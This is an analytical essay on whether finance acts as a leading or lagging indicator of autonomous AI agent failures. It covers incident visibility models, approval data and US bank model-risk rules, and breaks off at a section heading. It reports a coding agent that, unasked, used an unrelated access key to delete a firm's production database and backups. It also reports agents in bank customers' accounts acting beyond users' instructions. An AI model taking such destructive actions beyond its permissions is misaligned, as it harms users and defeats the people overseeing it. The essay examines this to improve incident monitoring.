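# Heavily Regulated Sectors as Leading or Lagging Indicators of Autonomous AI Failure

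## What it would mean for a regulated sector to lead or to lag

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as payments, code or trading orders. Banks, brokers, software firms and online shops now run agents, which sometimes do damage that nobody asked for. Finance differs from most other users because regulators examine its firms and require them to keep records, test their models and report some kinds of failure. Watching finance may therefore give early warning of problems with agents, but it may also be unreliable, because banks adopt new software slowly and tell regulators much that they tell no one else.

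In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the test systems of PocketOS, an American firm whose software car-rental companies use to manage bookings. The Australian Computer Society's online magazine reported that the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access key unrelated to its task, and used the key to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live customer database and the latest backups. The founder of PocketOS, Jeremy Crane, posted an account on the social network X that included the agent's written admission that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

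Suppose an agent at a large bank does the same thing to the records of a loan-servicing system. The bank probably has backups elsewhere, a log of the command, and a duty to tell an authority if the outage is serious enough. Its customers probably see a notice about a technical problem. The public would very likely hear about the start-up's mistake first, but it is much less obvious which of the two would end up better explained.

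### Terms

Some firms in finance use the word "agent" for assistants that give advice but cannot act, according to *The Next Wave Arrives*, a market survey by the nonprofit FinRegLab (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025). Here, a program counts as an agent only if it can act, for example by moving $500 to avoid an overdraft rather than just suggesting the transfer.

An *autonomous failure* is harm or a serious error caused by an agent's action that no person approved and no attacker directed. The PocketOS incident qualifies. The definition excludes the breach described in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026), because a bank employee uploaded the customer data to an unauthorised AI app. It also excludes a payment that an agent makes because a thief hid instructions in an invoice.

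The line between autonomous failure and human error is hard to draw when a person clicks "approve" without reading. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have started to worry that people check a model less carefully when it is right most of the time. Under the definition, a bad payment that a bored clerk approves is not an autonomous failure, and the bank would probably record it as human error. Finance has many clerks review AI decisions, so its count of autonomous failures may leave out more of these cases than a start-up's does.

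If the clerk reads the request and refuses it, the error is a *near miss*, meaning that someone caught it before it did harm. Aviation has long treated near misses as evidence in their own right. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes how US aviation agencies record accidents, which involve serious damage or casualties, as well as the incidents and near misses that precede them. Few other fields do this as well as aviation. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aviation's mature confidential reporting with the less standardised practices in healthcare AI and content moderation.

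A *supervisor* is the public authority that examines a financial firm. For a US national bank, it is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), whose examiners can ask to see the bank's internal test results. Much of what they examine falls under *model risk management*, the practice of listing, testing, independently challenging and monitoring the models a bank relies on. For example, before a credit model may turn down applicants, a team that did not build it looks for faults. An *audit trail* is a time-stamped record that can be used to reconstruct a decision or order. For a share order, it includes what sent the order, when, and at what price. In a *lightly governed sector*, no rule requires firms to report an automated system's failures to an authority or to log its decisions.

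A sector is a *leading indicator* if its failures become known before the same kind of failure does elsewhere. If banks had reported in 2025 that agents were deleting data with stray keys, Crane could have read about it in time. A sector is a *lagging indicator* if its failures become known only afterwards, for example in a regulator's order in 2028, after a dozen start-ups have reported the same kind of failure.

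That comparison needs a rule for what counts as the same kind of failure, and the rule should probably be based on mechanism rather than damage. An access key with too many permissions can cause losses as different as a lost car booking and a misdirected wire transfer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template, which is to count how many events occur per period among a group with a given opportunity for harm. For PocketOS, the question might be how many firms whose coding agents can reach live systems lose data each year to a deletion nobody approved. An analyst can ask banks the same question. The answers should carry over to some degree since, as Quick and colleagues found, many financial firms build their applications on general-purpose models that other sectors also use.

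### Five dates

Whether a sector reveals failures early depends on who needs the information. Every failure has up to five dates: when it began, when the firm found it, when the supervisor learned of it, when the public learned of it, and when someone publicly explained the cause.

The table compares PocketOS with a case from banking. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts, and that some of these agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. The comparison is imperfect because the agents belonged to customers, not to the banks. The PocketOS dates come from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), and ACS.

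| Date | PocketOS | Agents in bank customers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure began | 24 April 2026 | Not given |
| Firm found it | By 25 April | Some time before 22 October 2026 |
| Supervisor heard | No supervisor | Not given |
| Public heard | 25 April, from the founder | 22 October, from unnamed sources |
| Cause explained in public | Four days later, by the cloud provider | No explanation given |

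At PocketOS, the firm and the public learned of the failure within about a day of each other. At a bank the gap could be months, with the supervisor finding out somewhere in between. Finance could therefore be a leading indicator for supervisors and a lagging one for the public. Even supervisors' worries tend to reach the public indirectly. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) bases its account of regulators stepping up their work on AI risk on six unnamed people.

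"Clear" depends on the fifth date, and on that measure the PocketOS case looks less impressive than its speed suggests. Crane first said that three months of reservations were gone. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also recorded significant data loss. Then Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. He also explained that the agent had found the key on the user's own machine and sent its command to an old entry point that bypassed protections Railway had already built.

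That is a decent explanation, and it arrived within a week. But it came from a company that Crane was publicly blaming, while other people on X blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Nobody in the dispute was neutral. The agent's "confession" is also weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain its actions will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused them.

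In the banking case, there is no explanation to dispute. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a user authorised an agent or the agent got in some other way. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Both statements may be true, but outsiders cannot check them.

### Why finance might lead

Finance could be a leading indicator because its firms can detect agent failures internally. Accounts have to balance, so if an agent sends a payment to the wrong place, back-office staff must reconcile the discrepancy, often the same day. They can then use the audit trail to trace the error to the agent's action. Model risk management should catch some failures even earlier, in testing, before any customer interacts with the agent.

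The duty to report also matters, because without it disclosure depends on one person's choice. The public knows about PocketOS because Crane chose to post about it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases hold only what someone reported publicly or volunteered, and that outsiders cannot analyse reports that stay inside a company. It recommends mandatory reporting with enough detail to identify causes. Finance already has roughly this for other kinds of incidents.

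Failures in regulated sectors also leave documents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which sorts responses to AI incidents using 9,705 news articles, notes that legal actions, regulatory orders and settlements are public more often than other responses. A regulator that fines a bank has to set out what happened, usually after reading the logs. This is only indirect evidence that finance leads on the fifth date, because the paper is describing a bias in its own data and doesn't compare sectors.

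### Why finance might lag

A bank cannot have agent failures until it deploys agents. Quick and colleagues found in September 2025 that deposit-taking institutions rely more on manual processes, old core systems and siloed data than AI start-ups and digital-only lenders do. Identity checks also slow adoption, because laws and login pages are generally designed for human customers. Quick and colleagues expected banks in particular to be slow to adopt customer-facing uses. Their survey is more than a year old and adoption has surely advanced since, but announcements are a poor guide to how far. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of AI adoption cautiously, partly because the industry has no clear definition of it.

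When banks do use agents, they often require a person to approve the agent's actions. If that person is paying attention, failures become near misses, which banks rarely disclose publicly. Banks report the failures that the person misses to the banking supervisor in confidence.

The firm's own date is also a problem, which weakens the optimistic case above. An agent can take an unexpected step while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that the resulting weakness may be hard to spot in real time and may compound while the agent keeps working. Reconciliation, which catches missing money, won't catch an agent that has widened its own permissions but hasn't yet moved any funds.

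### Or some of each

Finance may lead for some kinds of failure and lag for others. It may lead for trading failures, because bots were trading on their own within set limits years before the current generation of agents, and a bad order can move a public price in seconds. It seems to lag for destructive coding errors, because a start-up will give a coding agent broad powers long before a bank does.

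Other kinds are harder to place. The financial firms that Quick and colleagues studied had deployed agents largely for internal work such as screening for fraud. A mistake there may stay unknown outside the firm until a customer whose account the agent froze complains. An underwriting agent that is slightly too harsh on one group of applicants might never make the news. Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. A lender's records and a supervisor's examination may be the only way to discover that kind of harm, so finance could provide the clearest account of it, but years late.

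This mixed view is the most plausible of the three before looking at the evidence. It is also the easiest to keep whatever the evidence shows, so it is useful only if its holders say in advance which kinds of failure a sector will lead on and which it will lag on. A fair version would predict that finance leads on trading and payment errors and lags on software and customer-service errors.

### Finance is not one sector

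The discussion so far has treated "finance" as if it meant large banks, but the sector is governed by many sets of rules with different aims, including financial stability, the soundness of particular institutions and consumer protection. In the United States, large banks are under examination more or less all year. Brokers answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, and keep some of the most detailed order records in any business. A hedge fund's manager may see an SEC examiner only occasionally, and if an AI agent loses the fund's money, investors see a poor monthly return and perhaps receive a letter.

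Lending start-ups often lend through a partner bank, so the bank's supervisor oversees them only indirectly. Consumer law applies to them as it does to the bank, but their day-to-day controls can be much more like PocketOS's than the bank's.

Regulation varies most widely in crypto. Some firms hold licences and face examiners, while some projects are just code on a public blockchain, with no company to examine. Anyone can read the transactions on a public blockchain, so if an agent empties a wallet there, the public can see it. Failures may well become public first in the least regulated part of finance, which would be hard to reconcile with any theory that regulation is what makes failures visible.

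### Silence from banks

Forecasters, insurers and policymakers want to know how often agents fail, but they can only work from the failures they hear about. Few reports from banks could mean that controls work, that banks run few agents, or that their agents fail often and nobody outside hears. A low count alone therefore doesn't show that agents are safe where firms govern them well. Distinguishing these explanations takes some simple arithmetic about how much firms use agents and what share of failures becomes visible.

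According to Mengesha and colleagues, one basic error in reading incident counts is to treat sparse or missing data as absence of harm. They advise abstaining when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude, as it easily could for bank agents. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* points out that, in comparisons, a larger unreported share of incidents widens the range of true differences that fit the same data.

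Under-reporting could also get worse over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, notes that reports to the AI Incident Database rise when the public is paying attention to AI and may fall as AI becomes routine. It says that under-reporting is probably much the stronger effect. A forecaster could then see reported incidents fall while actual failures rose.

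Company filings are only partly helpful. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents against SEC filings. A match means that a company disclosed the relevant type of risk, not that it adequately described the incident. The sample also excludes private firms, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

According to Mills, many banks cannot yet tell whether an agent in a customer's account is doing what the customer wanted. A forecaster who reads that Morgan Stanley has seen no rogue agents should therefore first ask how the bank would detect one.

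## A model of how failures become visible

Detecting an agent's failure is only the first step towards a public record of it. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, an incident database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit that database's definition of an incident.

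Suppose a bank's fraud agent wrongly freezes forty accounts. Customers complain, so the bank detects the problem quickly. If its staff blame an old fraud rule instead of the agent, the failure drops out at the second filter. If they trace it to the agent, the audit trail preserves a record, and the bank apologises to the forty customers and tells its examiner, but no journalist hears about it.

Losses compound across the six filters. If each filter lets through 80% of the failures that reach it, about 26% of all failures end up in the database. If each lets through 60%, fewer than 5% do. A bank can therefore keep excellent logs and still add almost nothing to the public record.

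Researchers have rough numbers for some of the filters. On disclosure, *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies reported only 33 of its 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their securities filings. All of those incidents had reached a public database by some other route, so the figure shows how rarely the company is the source, but not how many incidents nobody reported. Victims aren't a dependable source either. Mengesha and colleagues cite American research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The capture filter depends on a small group of volunteers. The AI Incident Database received 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions from 123 named contributors, most of whom seem to submit articles they happen to read.

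### Does regulation widen the funnel?

Mengesha and colleagues list "in regulated sectors" among the traits they think make an incident likely to reach a database, alongside harm that is sudden, dramatic and suffered by vocal English speakers. One of their examples is a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. But their example of an incident that probably won't be recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, and lending is regulated in much of the world. The list is a judgement about bias in databases, not a measurement, and I would read it narrowly, as suggesting that regulation probably helps most in getting harms recorded when they are already conspicuous.

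Their case study of cyberattacks on financial firms, which uses Verizon's annual reports on data breaches, supports the same conclusion. Among large financial organisations, confirmed breaches made up about 87% of recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next. For financial firms of all sizes, the shares were only 28% and 34%. Attacks on large firms surely don't succeed that often. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that disclosure rules push these firms to investigate possible breaches thoroughly, while they settle other incidents internally. This evidence concerns attacks, but reporting rules probably affect the visibility of autonomous failures in the same way. They expose the kinds of events they cover, which may not include an agent's mistakes.

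### From the funnel to a waiting time

A raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much they use the technology, and how often it fails when used. For US driverless cars, the count was misleading because it rose from 2024 to 2025 while the estimated crash rate fell. Mengesha and colleagues used figures of 537 reported crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that miles driven rose from about 57 million to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4.

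A simple model keeps these quantities apart. Let E be *exposure*, here the number of agents at work in a sector, and let h be the *failure rate*, the number of failures per agent per month. The sector then has E × h failures a month. Only a share of them, the *visibility* v, ever reaches a given audience, so that audience learns of E × h × v failures a month on average. If events arrive at a steady average rate, the average wait for the first one is one divided by the rate. An event that happens 0.1 times a month takes ten months to turn up, on average. Finally, news takes time to travel, so the model adds a delay d:

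**expected wait = 1 / (E × h × v) + d**

Both v and d depend on the audience. Measuring d also requires dates that people agree on. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission's incident reports distinguish a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them. The end date could be the day the firm fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

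The numbers in this example are invented. A lightly governed sector runs 100 agents, each of which fails 0.02 times a month. One failure in twenty becomes public, a month after it happens. A regulated sector runs 10 agents that fail half as often. Its supervisor sees 90% of failures immediately, and a fifth of those become public a year later.

| | Light sector, public | Regulated sector, supervisor | Regulated sector, public |
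|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure E | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Failure rate h, per month | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Visibility v | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Delay d, in months | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Expected wait, in months | 11 | 11 | 68 |

The careful sector's supervisor learns of that sector's first failure at about the same time as the public learns of the careless sector's first failure. The public waits more than five and a half years to learn of the careful sector's first failure.

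These are averages, and luck matters a lot with rare events. In the example, the supervisor has about a 52% chance of hearing of a failure before the public hears of one in the light sector. The public has about a 5% chance of hearing of a failure in the regulated sector before one in the light sector. A single case in which a bank's failure became public first would therefore be weak evidence that finance leads.

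Abolishing the publication delay would cut the 68-month wait only to about 56 months. Publishing every failure, but still a year late, would cut it to 22 months. Doing both would cut it to 10 months, one month less than the wait in the light sector.

### The break-even condition

Ignoring delay, the regulated sector leads if its visible failures arrive faster, meaning that its E × h × v is larger than the light sector's. Rearranging gives:

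**v(regulated) / v(light) > [E(light) × h(light)] / [E(regulated) × h(regulated)]**

To be the leading indicator, the regulated sector needs an advantage in visibility that exceeds the light sector's advantage in number of failures. In the example, the light sector has 2 failures a month and the regulated sector has 0.1, so the visibility advantage must be more than 20 times. It is 18 times for the supervisor, which is just short, and 3.6 times for the public.

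Visibility can't exceed 100%, so if 5% of failures in the lightly regulated sector become visible, the heavily regulated sector's visibility can be at most 20 times higher. Even if every failure in the heavily regulated sector became public, the two sectors would only have the same number of visible failures, because the heavily regulated sector has so few to reveal.

If better controls halve the regulated sector's failure rate, customers benefit, but the supervisor's expected wait doubles to 22 months. Better controls therefore make finance less useful as a warning of what agents do wrong, unless banks can learn from the errors they prevent.

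The condition also implies that a sector's position can change even if the rules don't. If the regulated sector also reached 100 agents, its supervisor would wait about one month. The public would still wait almost 18 months, longer than in the light sector, because the publication delay alone exceeds the light sector's whole wait. How far finance already lets agents act is therefore central to the question.

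### What silence proves

Surgeons faced a version of this problem when some reported new operations with no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a useful rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If nothing has gone wrong in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent that has made 3,000 payments without an error could still have a true error rate of one in a thousand.

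That assumes somebody would have noticed an error. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were (visibility) and how many patients the researchers followed for how long (exposure). If checks reveal only a share v of failures, the limit rises to 3/(n × v). *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. An absence of reports is decent evidence that burglary is rare in a city if it covers 99% of residents, but not if it covers 10%.

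In the invented example, suppose someone wants to show that the regulated sector's agents fail less often than the light sector's 0.02 times a month. If each month of one agent's work counts as a trial, the supervisor would need about 17 months without seeing a failure. The public would need about 83 months, plus the year's delay, or nearly eight years in total. A year or two without failures in the newspapers is therefore very little evidence that banks' agents are safer.

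The 3/n rule can also make a group with no failures look worse than one with some. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is difficult to use for comparing options because it doesn't extend simply to cases where something did go wrong. Suppose a bank has no failures in 60 agent-months and a start-up has 4 in 400. The bank's upper limit is 5% and the start-up's observed rate is 1%. These figures don't show that the bank's agents are worse, because an upper limit can't be compared directly with an observed rate.

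An analyst also cannot solve this problem by dividing public reports by usage. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug safety advises companies against using the rate of spontaneous reports to state how common a side effect is. AI incident databases also consist of voluntary reports, so the same warning should apply to them.

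### Refusals as data

A bank that requires human approval for every action its AI agents take will record zero autonomous failures, however many mistakes the agents make, because an approved mistake counts as human error and a rejected one counts as a near miss.

Approval stops only some errors. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people with a conventional approval prompt allowed 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%), while people with a prompt redesigned to show consequences allowed 29 of 120 (24%). People who saw the same facts as a plain chronological log allowed 39, so most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the remaining gap could be chance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve actions as they came up allowed 96 of 238 that went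 beyond the agent's task (40%).

Real reviewers may do worse, since they see a long run of harmless requests before a harmful one. The AI developer Anthropic reported, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, and it acknowledged that most of them probably concerned safe, routine commands, but users who approve nearly every prompt may well stop reading them.

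Reviewers' refusals may be the only direct evidence of how often a supervised agent tries to do something wrong. A bank could test its reviewers by occasionally planting a fake bad request. If they catch 45% of the fakes and nine real bad requests in a month, the agent probably made about 20 bad requests, of which 11 went through. At a firm without human review, all 20 would have been autonomous failures. If the bank logs its refusals, it can therefore calculate a failure rate comparable with the start-up's.

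A count of refusals isn't enough on its own, though, because reviewers with the conventional prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also turned down about 8% of legitimate requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are bad. At the experiment's rates, reviewers would refuse four or five of the bad requests and about 82 of the good ones, so only about one refusal in nineteen would concern a real error. The log needs to include the reason for each refusal, and someone has to check those reasons afterwards. Even then, the information stays inside the bank unless an examiner asks for it.

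### Where the model breaks

The formula treats each agent's failures as independent, which is doubtful when many agents run on the same underlying model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a language model bet on the answers to questions. They measured how strongly the copies' errors correlated, ρ, and computed an effective number of independent forecasters:

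**N(effective) = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

With ρ at 0.70, ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more barely helped. Across different models, ρ was about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The experiment used fairly small models and questions with two possible answers, many of them about popular misconceptions, so the exact figures shouldn't carry over to payment agents. Agents working on different tasks probably fail together less often than agents answering the same question. But buying from several suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

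When agents share errors, the absence of visible failures is weaker evidence that they are safe, because a thousand agents passing the same easy test is little more evidence than one agent passing it. But shared errors also make it more useful to watch other sectors. If a start-up and a bank use the same model, the bank can learn something about its own agents from the start-up's accident.

Correlation also makes failures arrive in clusters. Suppose agents in the invented example always fail five at a time, while the total number of failures and each failure's separate chance of being noticed stay the same. The supervisor's expected wait rises from 11 months to 50, because failures occur on only a fifth as many occasions. The public's expected wait for news from the light sector rises only from 11 months to 12, because each cluster gives five chances that somebody talks, which nearly offsets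 the drop in occasions. Clustering therefore delays detection much more for an attentive observer of a small sector than for an inattentive observer of a large one.

Finance may be especially prone to clusters of failures. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names. They prove that a fault in a shared model leaves a minimum level of risk however many agents are added, and show that agents which respond to one another amplify a common shock. If each agent passes on half of the average harm among its peers, the total harm doubles. Agents with no model in common could still fail together if they defer to each other more under stress, although Nagaraj and Lee call that assumption a conjecture. Their parameters are illustrative, so the paper shows how such failures could happen but not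 how often they do.

Constant rates are another simplification. Firms are adding agents quickly, and developers change both the models and their permissions. If the regulated sector's exposure doubled every six months, the public's median wait would fall from about 50 months to about 27. An old estimate of h may also be useless for a new model with wider permissions.

Finally, the formula covers one kind of failure at a time and treats all failures of that kind as equally visible. Large losses are much easier to see than small ones, so a sector with few but expensive failures may be more visible than its average suggests. It is also hard to decide which failures are of the same kind. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes two vehicle collisions that a database might classify alike, although one involved detecting another vehicle's braking and the other involved understanding a stop sign.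 An analyst who relied on those labels would mistake the second crash for a repeat of the first.

### Rival predictions

The model narrows the dispute to a few measurable quantities. Finance can lead only if its failures are visible enough to outweigh their smaller number. It can lag only if its exposure is low, its delays are long, or both. The mixed view holds only if these quantities differ by kind of failure in the direction its holders named beforehand. The predictions below concern what the public learns, except where supervisors are mentioned.

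| Evidence | If finance leads | If finance lags | If it depends on the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on records and reports | Firms must report agents' errors, and the public can soon read about them | Reports go to supervisors in confidence, or no rule covers agents' errors | Prompt public notice for trading faults, little for other kinds |
| Past trading failures | Known within days and explained before similar failures elsewhere | Explained only after other sectors had seen the same fault | Known within days, even where other financial failures took years |
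| Past credit and investment models | Internal checks caught faults, and firms disclosed them early | Outsiders or heavy losses exposed faults years after they began | Late disclosure, but detailed explanations |
| Statistics on firms' disclosures | Most model errors appear, with short delays | Few appear, and long after the event | Large sudden losses appear, slow harms don't |
| Deployment | Agents in finance act without approval about as often as elsewhere | Agents in finance mostly advise or wait for approval | Wide freedom in a few tasks, such as trading |
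| Agent failures in 2025 and 2026 | Several kinds appear in finance first | Nearly every kind appears first in software or consumer services | Payment and trading errors appear first in finance, deleted data elsewhere |
| Experiments | Agents make errors that ordinary financial checks would catch | Agents make errors that pass those checks | Checks catch misdirected money but miss biased or gradual errors |
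| Cars, medical devices and aviation | Compulsory reports gave the public early warning | Compulsory reports came late or stayed confidential | Crashes came out quickly, subtle faults slowly |

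## What the rules make firms record, and who may read it

Suppose the loan-servicing agent in the earlier example deletes its records in December 2026, at an American bank with $500 billion in assets. Separate rules determine whether the bank had to test the agent first, whether it had to keep a log, whom it must tell, and whether anyone outside the bank can read the explanation. Much of finance's advantage in visibility comes from such rules, but they cover agents only patchily, and the advantage must be large for finance to be a leading indicator.

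### The model rules of 2011

For fifteen years, American banks managed their models under *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly and bankers call SR 11-7. It covered quantitative methods that turn data into numerical estimates, such as a formula that predicts how many borrowers will default.

The Federal Reserve expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models, including those in development and those it had recently retired. It also expected people who had not built a model and had no stake in the result to validate it by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its outputs with what later happened. The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough influence to get a model changed. Banks had to review each model at least once a year and document it well enough for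 someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and what its weaknesses were.

If such a model failed, an examiner could expect to find a file showing how the bank had tested it, what limits the testers had found, and when its results had begun to drift. Few start-ups keep such a file. But the file stayed with the bank and its examiners, so it was far more useful to the supervisor than to the public.

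### Why agents don't fit a yearly review

This routine suits a model that predicts loan defaults. In January, a bank validates a formula that predicts 3% of a group of borrowers will default within a year. The next January it counts the defaults, and if the figure is 6%, something is probably wrong with the formula. The comparison works because the bank used the same formula all year and eventually learns whether each prediction was right.

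An agent rarely stays the same for a year. The supplier may replace the language model, staff may rewrite the agent's instructions, or an engineer may connect it to a new payment system. Suppose such changes happen at random, six times a year on average. A version that passed review on 1 January would then run unchanged for about two months on average, and for the other ten months the bank would be running versions that nobody had validated.

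Each change also weakens the evidence from past success. The 3/n rule works only if every trial tests the same agent. Once the supplier swaps the model, earlier error-free payments are evidence about the new agent only if it behaves like the old one, and the bank does not yet know whether it does.

Outcomes are also harder to score. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, but an agent may take thirty steps to settle a billing dispute, and the settlement can look reasonable even if one of those steps was unauthorized. The agent may also take different steps for the same request on different days, so one clean test run is weak evidence that later runs will be clean.

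In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve asked for more frequent reviews where circumstances called for them, and continuous monitoring between reviews. A diligent bank could have re-tested an agent after every update it knew about. But it is doubtful whether agents counted as models, since actions such as making a payment or deleting a file aren't quantitative estimates. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve asked for "a rigorous control process" for qualitative methods outside its definition of a model, but didn't describe one.

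### Agents drop out of the guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13, lists the exclusion among its highlights. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

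The agencies loosened the rules even for the models they still cover. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, lists the changes. Banks no longer have to validate models at a set interval, and boards no longer have to review policy annually. Banks once had to obtain evidence from vendors about how they developed a model, but the standard is now "developing an understanding of the model". The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

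The Federal Reserve now ties the timing of validation partly to how often and how much a model changes, which would have suited agents better than the old guidance did, but the new guidance excludes agents. The agencies also exclude deterministic rule-based software from their definition of a model, so a simple payment bot that follows fixed rules is excluded on both grounds.

Several commentators replied that the exclusion doesn't free banks to do as they like. Sullivan & Cromwell wrote that agents remain subject to general risk management and governance expectations for banks. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, argues that the agencies left agents out because no fixed framework could keep pace with them, and that auditors will follow the data wherever it leads. The Federal Reserve's footnotes support this reading. Under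 them, a bank's general risk management should guide its controls over any tool outside the guidance, and the agencies can still act against "unsafe or unsound" practices caused by poor management of model risk.

That reply is right about the law, but it does little to make failures visible. Under a general duty to manage risk, one bank may log every command its agents issue, with a time stamp, while another keeps only the text of their conversations. Both can argue that they have complied, but if records disappeared, only the first could work out how. Some banks may not know how many agents they have. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether institutions have an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices. A bank without such an inventory can't state its exposure,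 so nobody can calculate its failure rate.

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned.

### What bank examiners may look for

The OCC acted first on agents, with instructions for its own staff. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The bulletin cites a recent executive order and defines "super intelligence" as the technologies previously covered by the term "artificial intelligence", along with their promise and potential, so the new term includes ordinary chatbots. Anyone who measures disclosure by searching for "artificial intelligence" may now miss official documents about it.

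The OCC sorts sixteen components into six pillars:

- Purpose covers what an agent has permission to do.
- Risk covers what would follow from a wrong output or action.
- Control covers ways of preventing unsafe actions, including human approval.
- Oversight covers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience covers how the bank detects a failure, contains it and recovers.
- Assurance covers the evidence that the controls keep working.

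The OCC also suggests an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, based on a use's potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a crude agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds other factors, including whether an action is reversible and how wide the agent's permissions are. The PocketOS agent would have scored badly on both, although its task was routine.

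The framework also deals with the validation problem. According to Morrison Foerster, the frequency and independence of a bank's checks may depend on how fast the system changes, whether its answers vary, and whether an outside supplier keeps updating it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Banks may set retention rules for the data agents generate, including logs, and their internal reports may cover incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation to customers. Resilience planning may cover outside agents that enter through the bank's own channels, like those Mills reported in customers' accounts.

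The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks and uses the word "may" in nearly every case. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank that did everything the framework describes would have excellent records of its agents' failures, but the incident reports would be internal. The framework notes only that existing laws and contracts could require banks to notify others.

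Banks probably do more in practice than the written rules require. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't binding. Regulators have also been asking banks what limits they place on advanced models and how they monitor them. A bank that kept an agent's log will probably give it to an examiner who asks.

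### How hard an examiner can press

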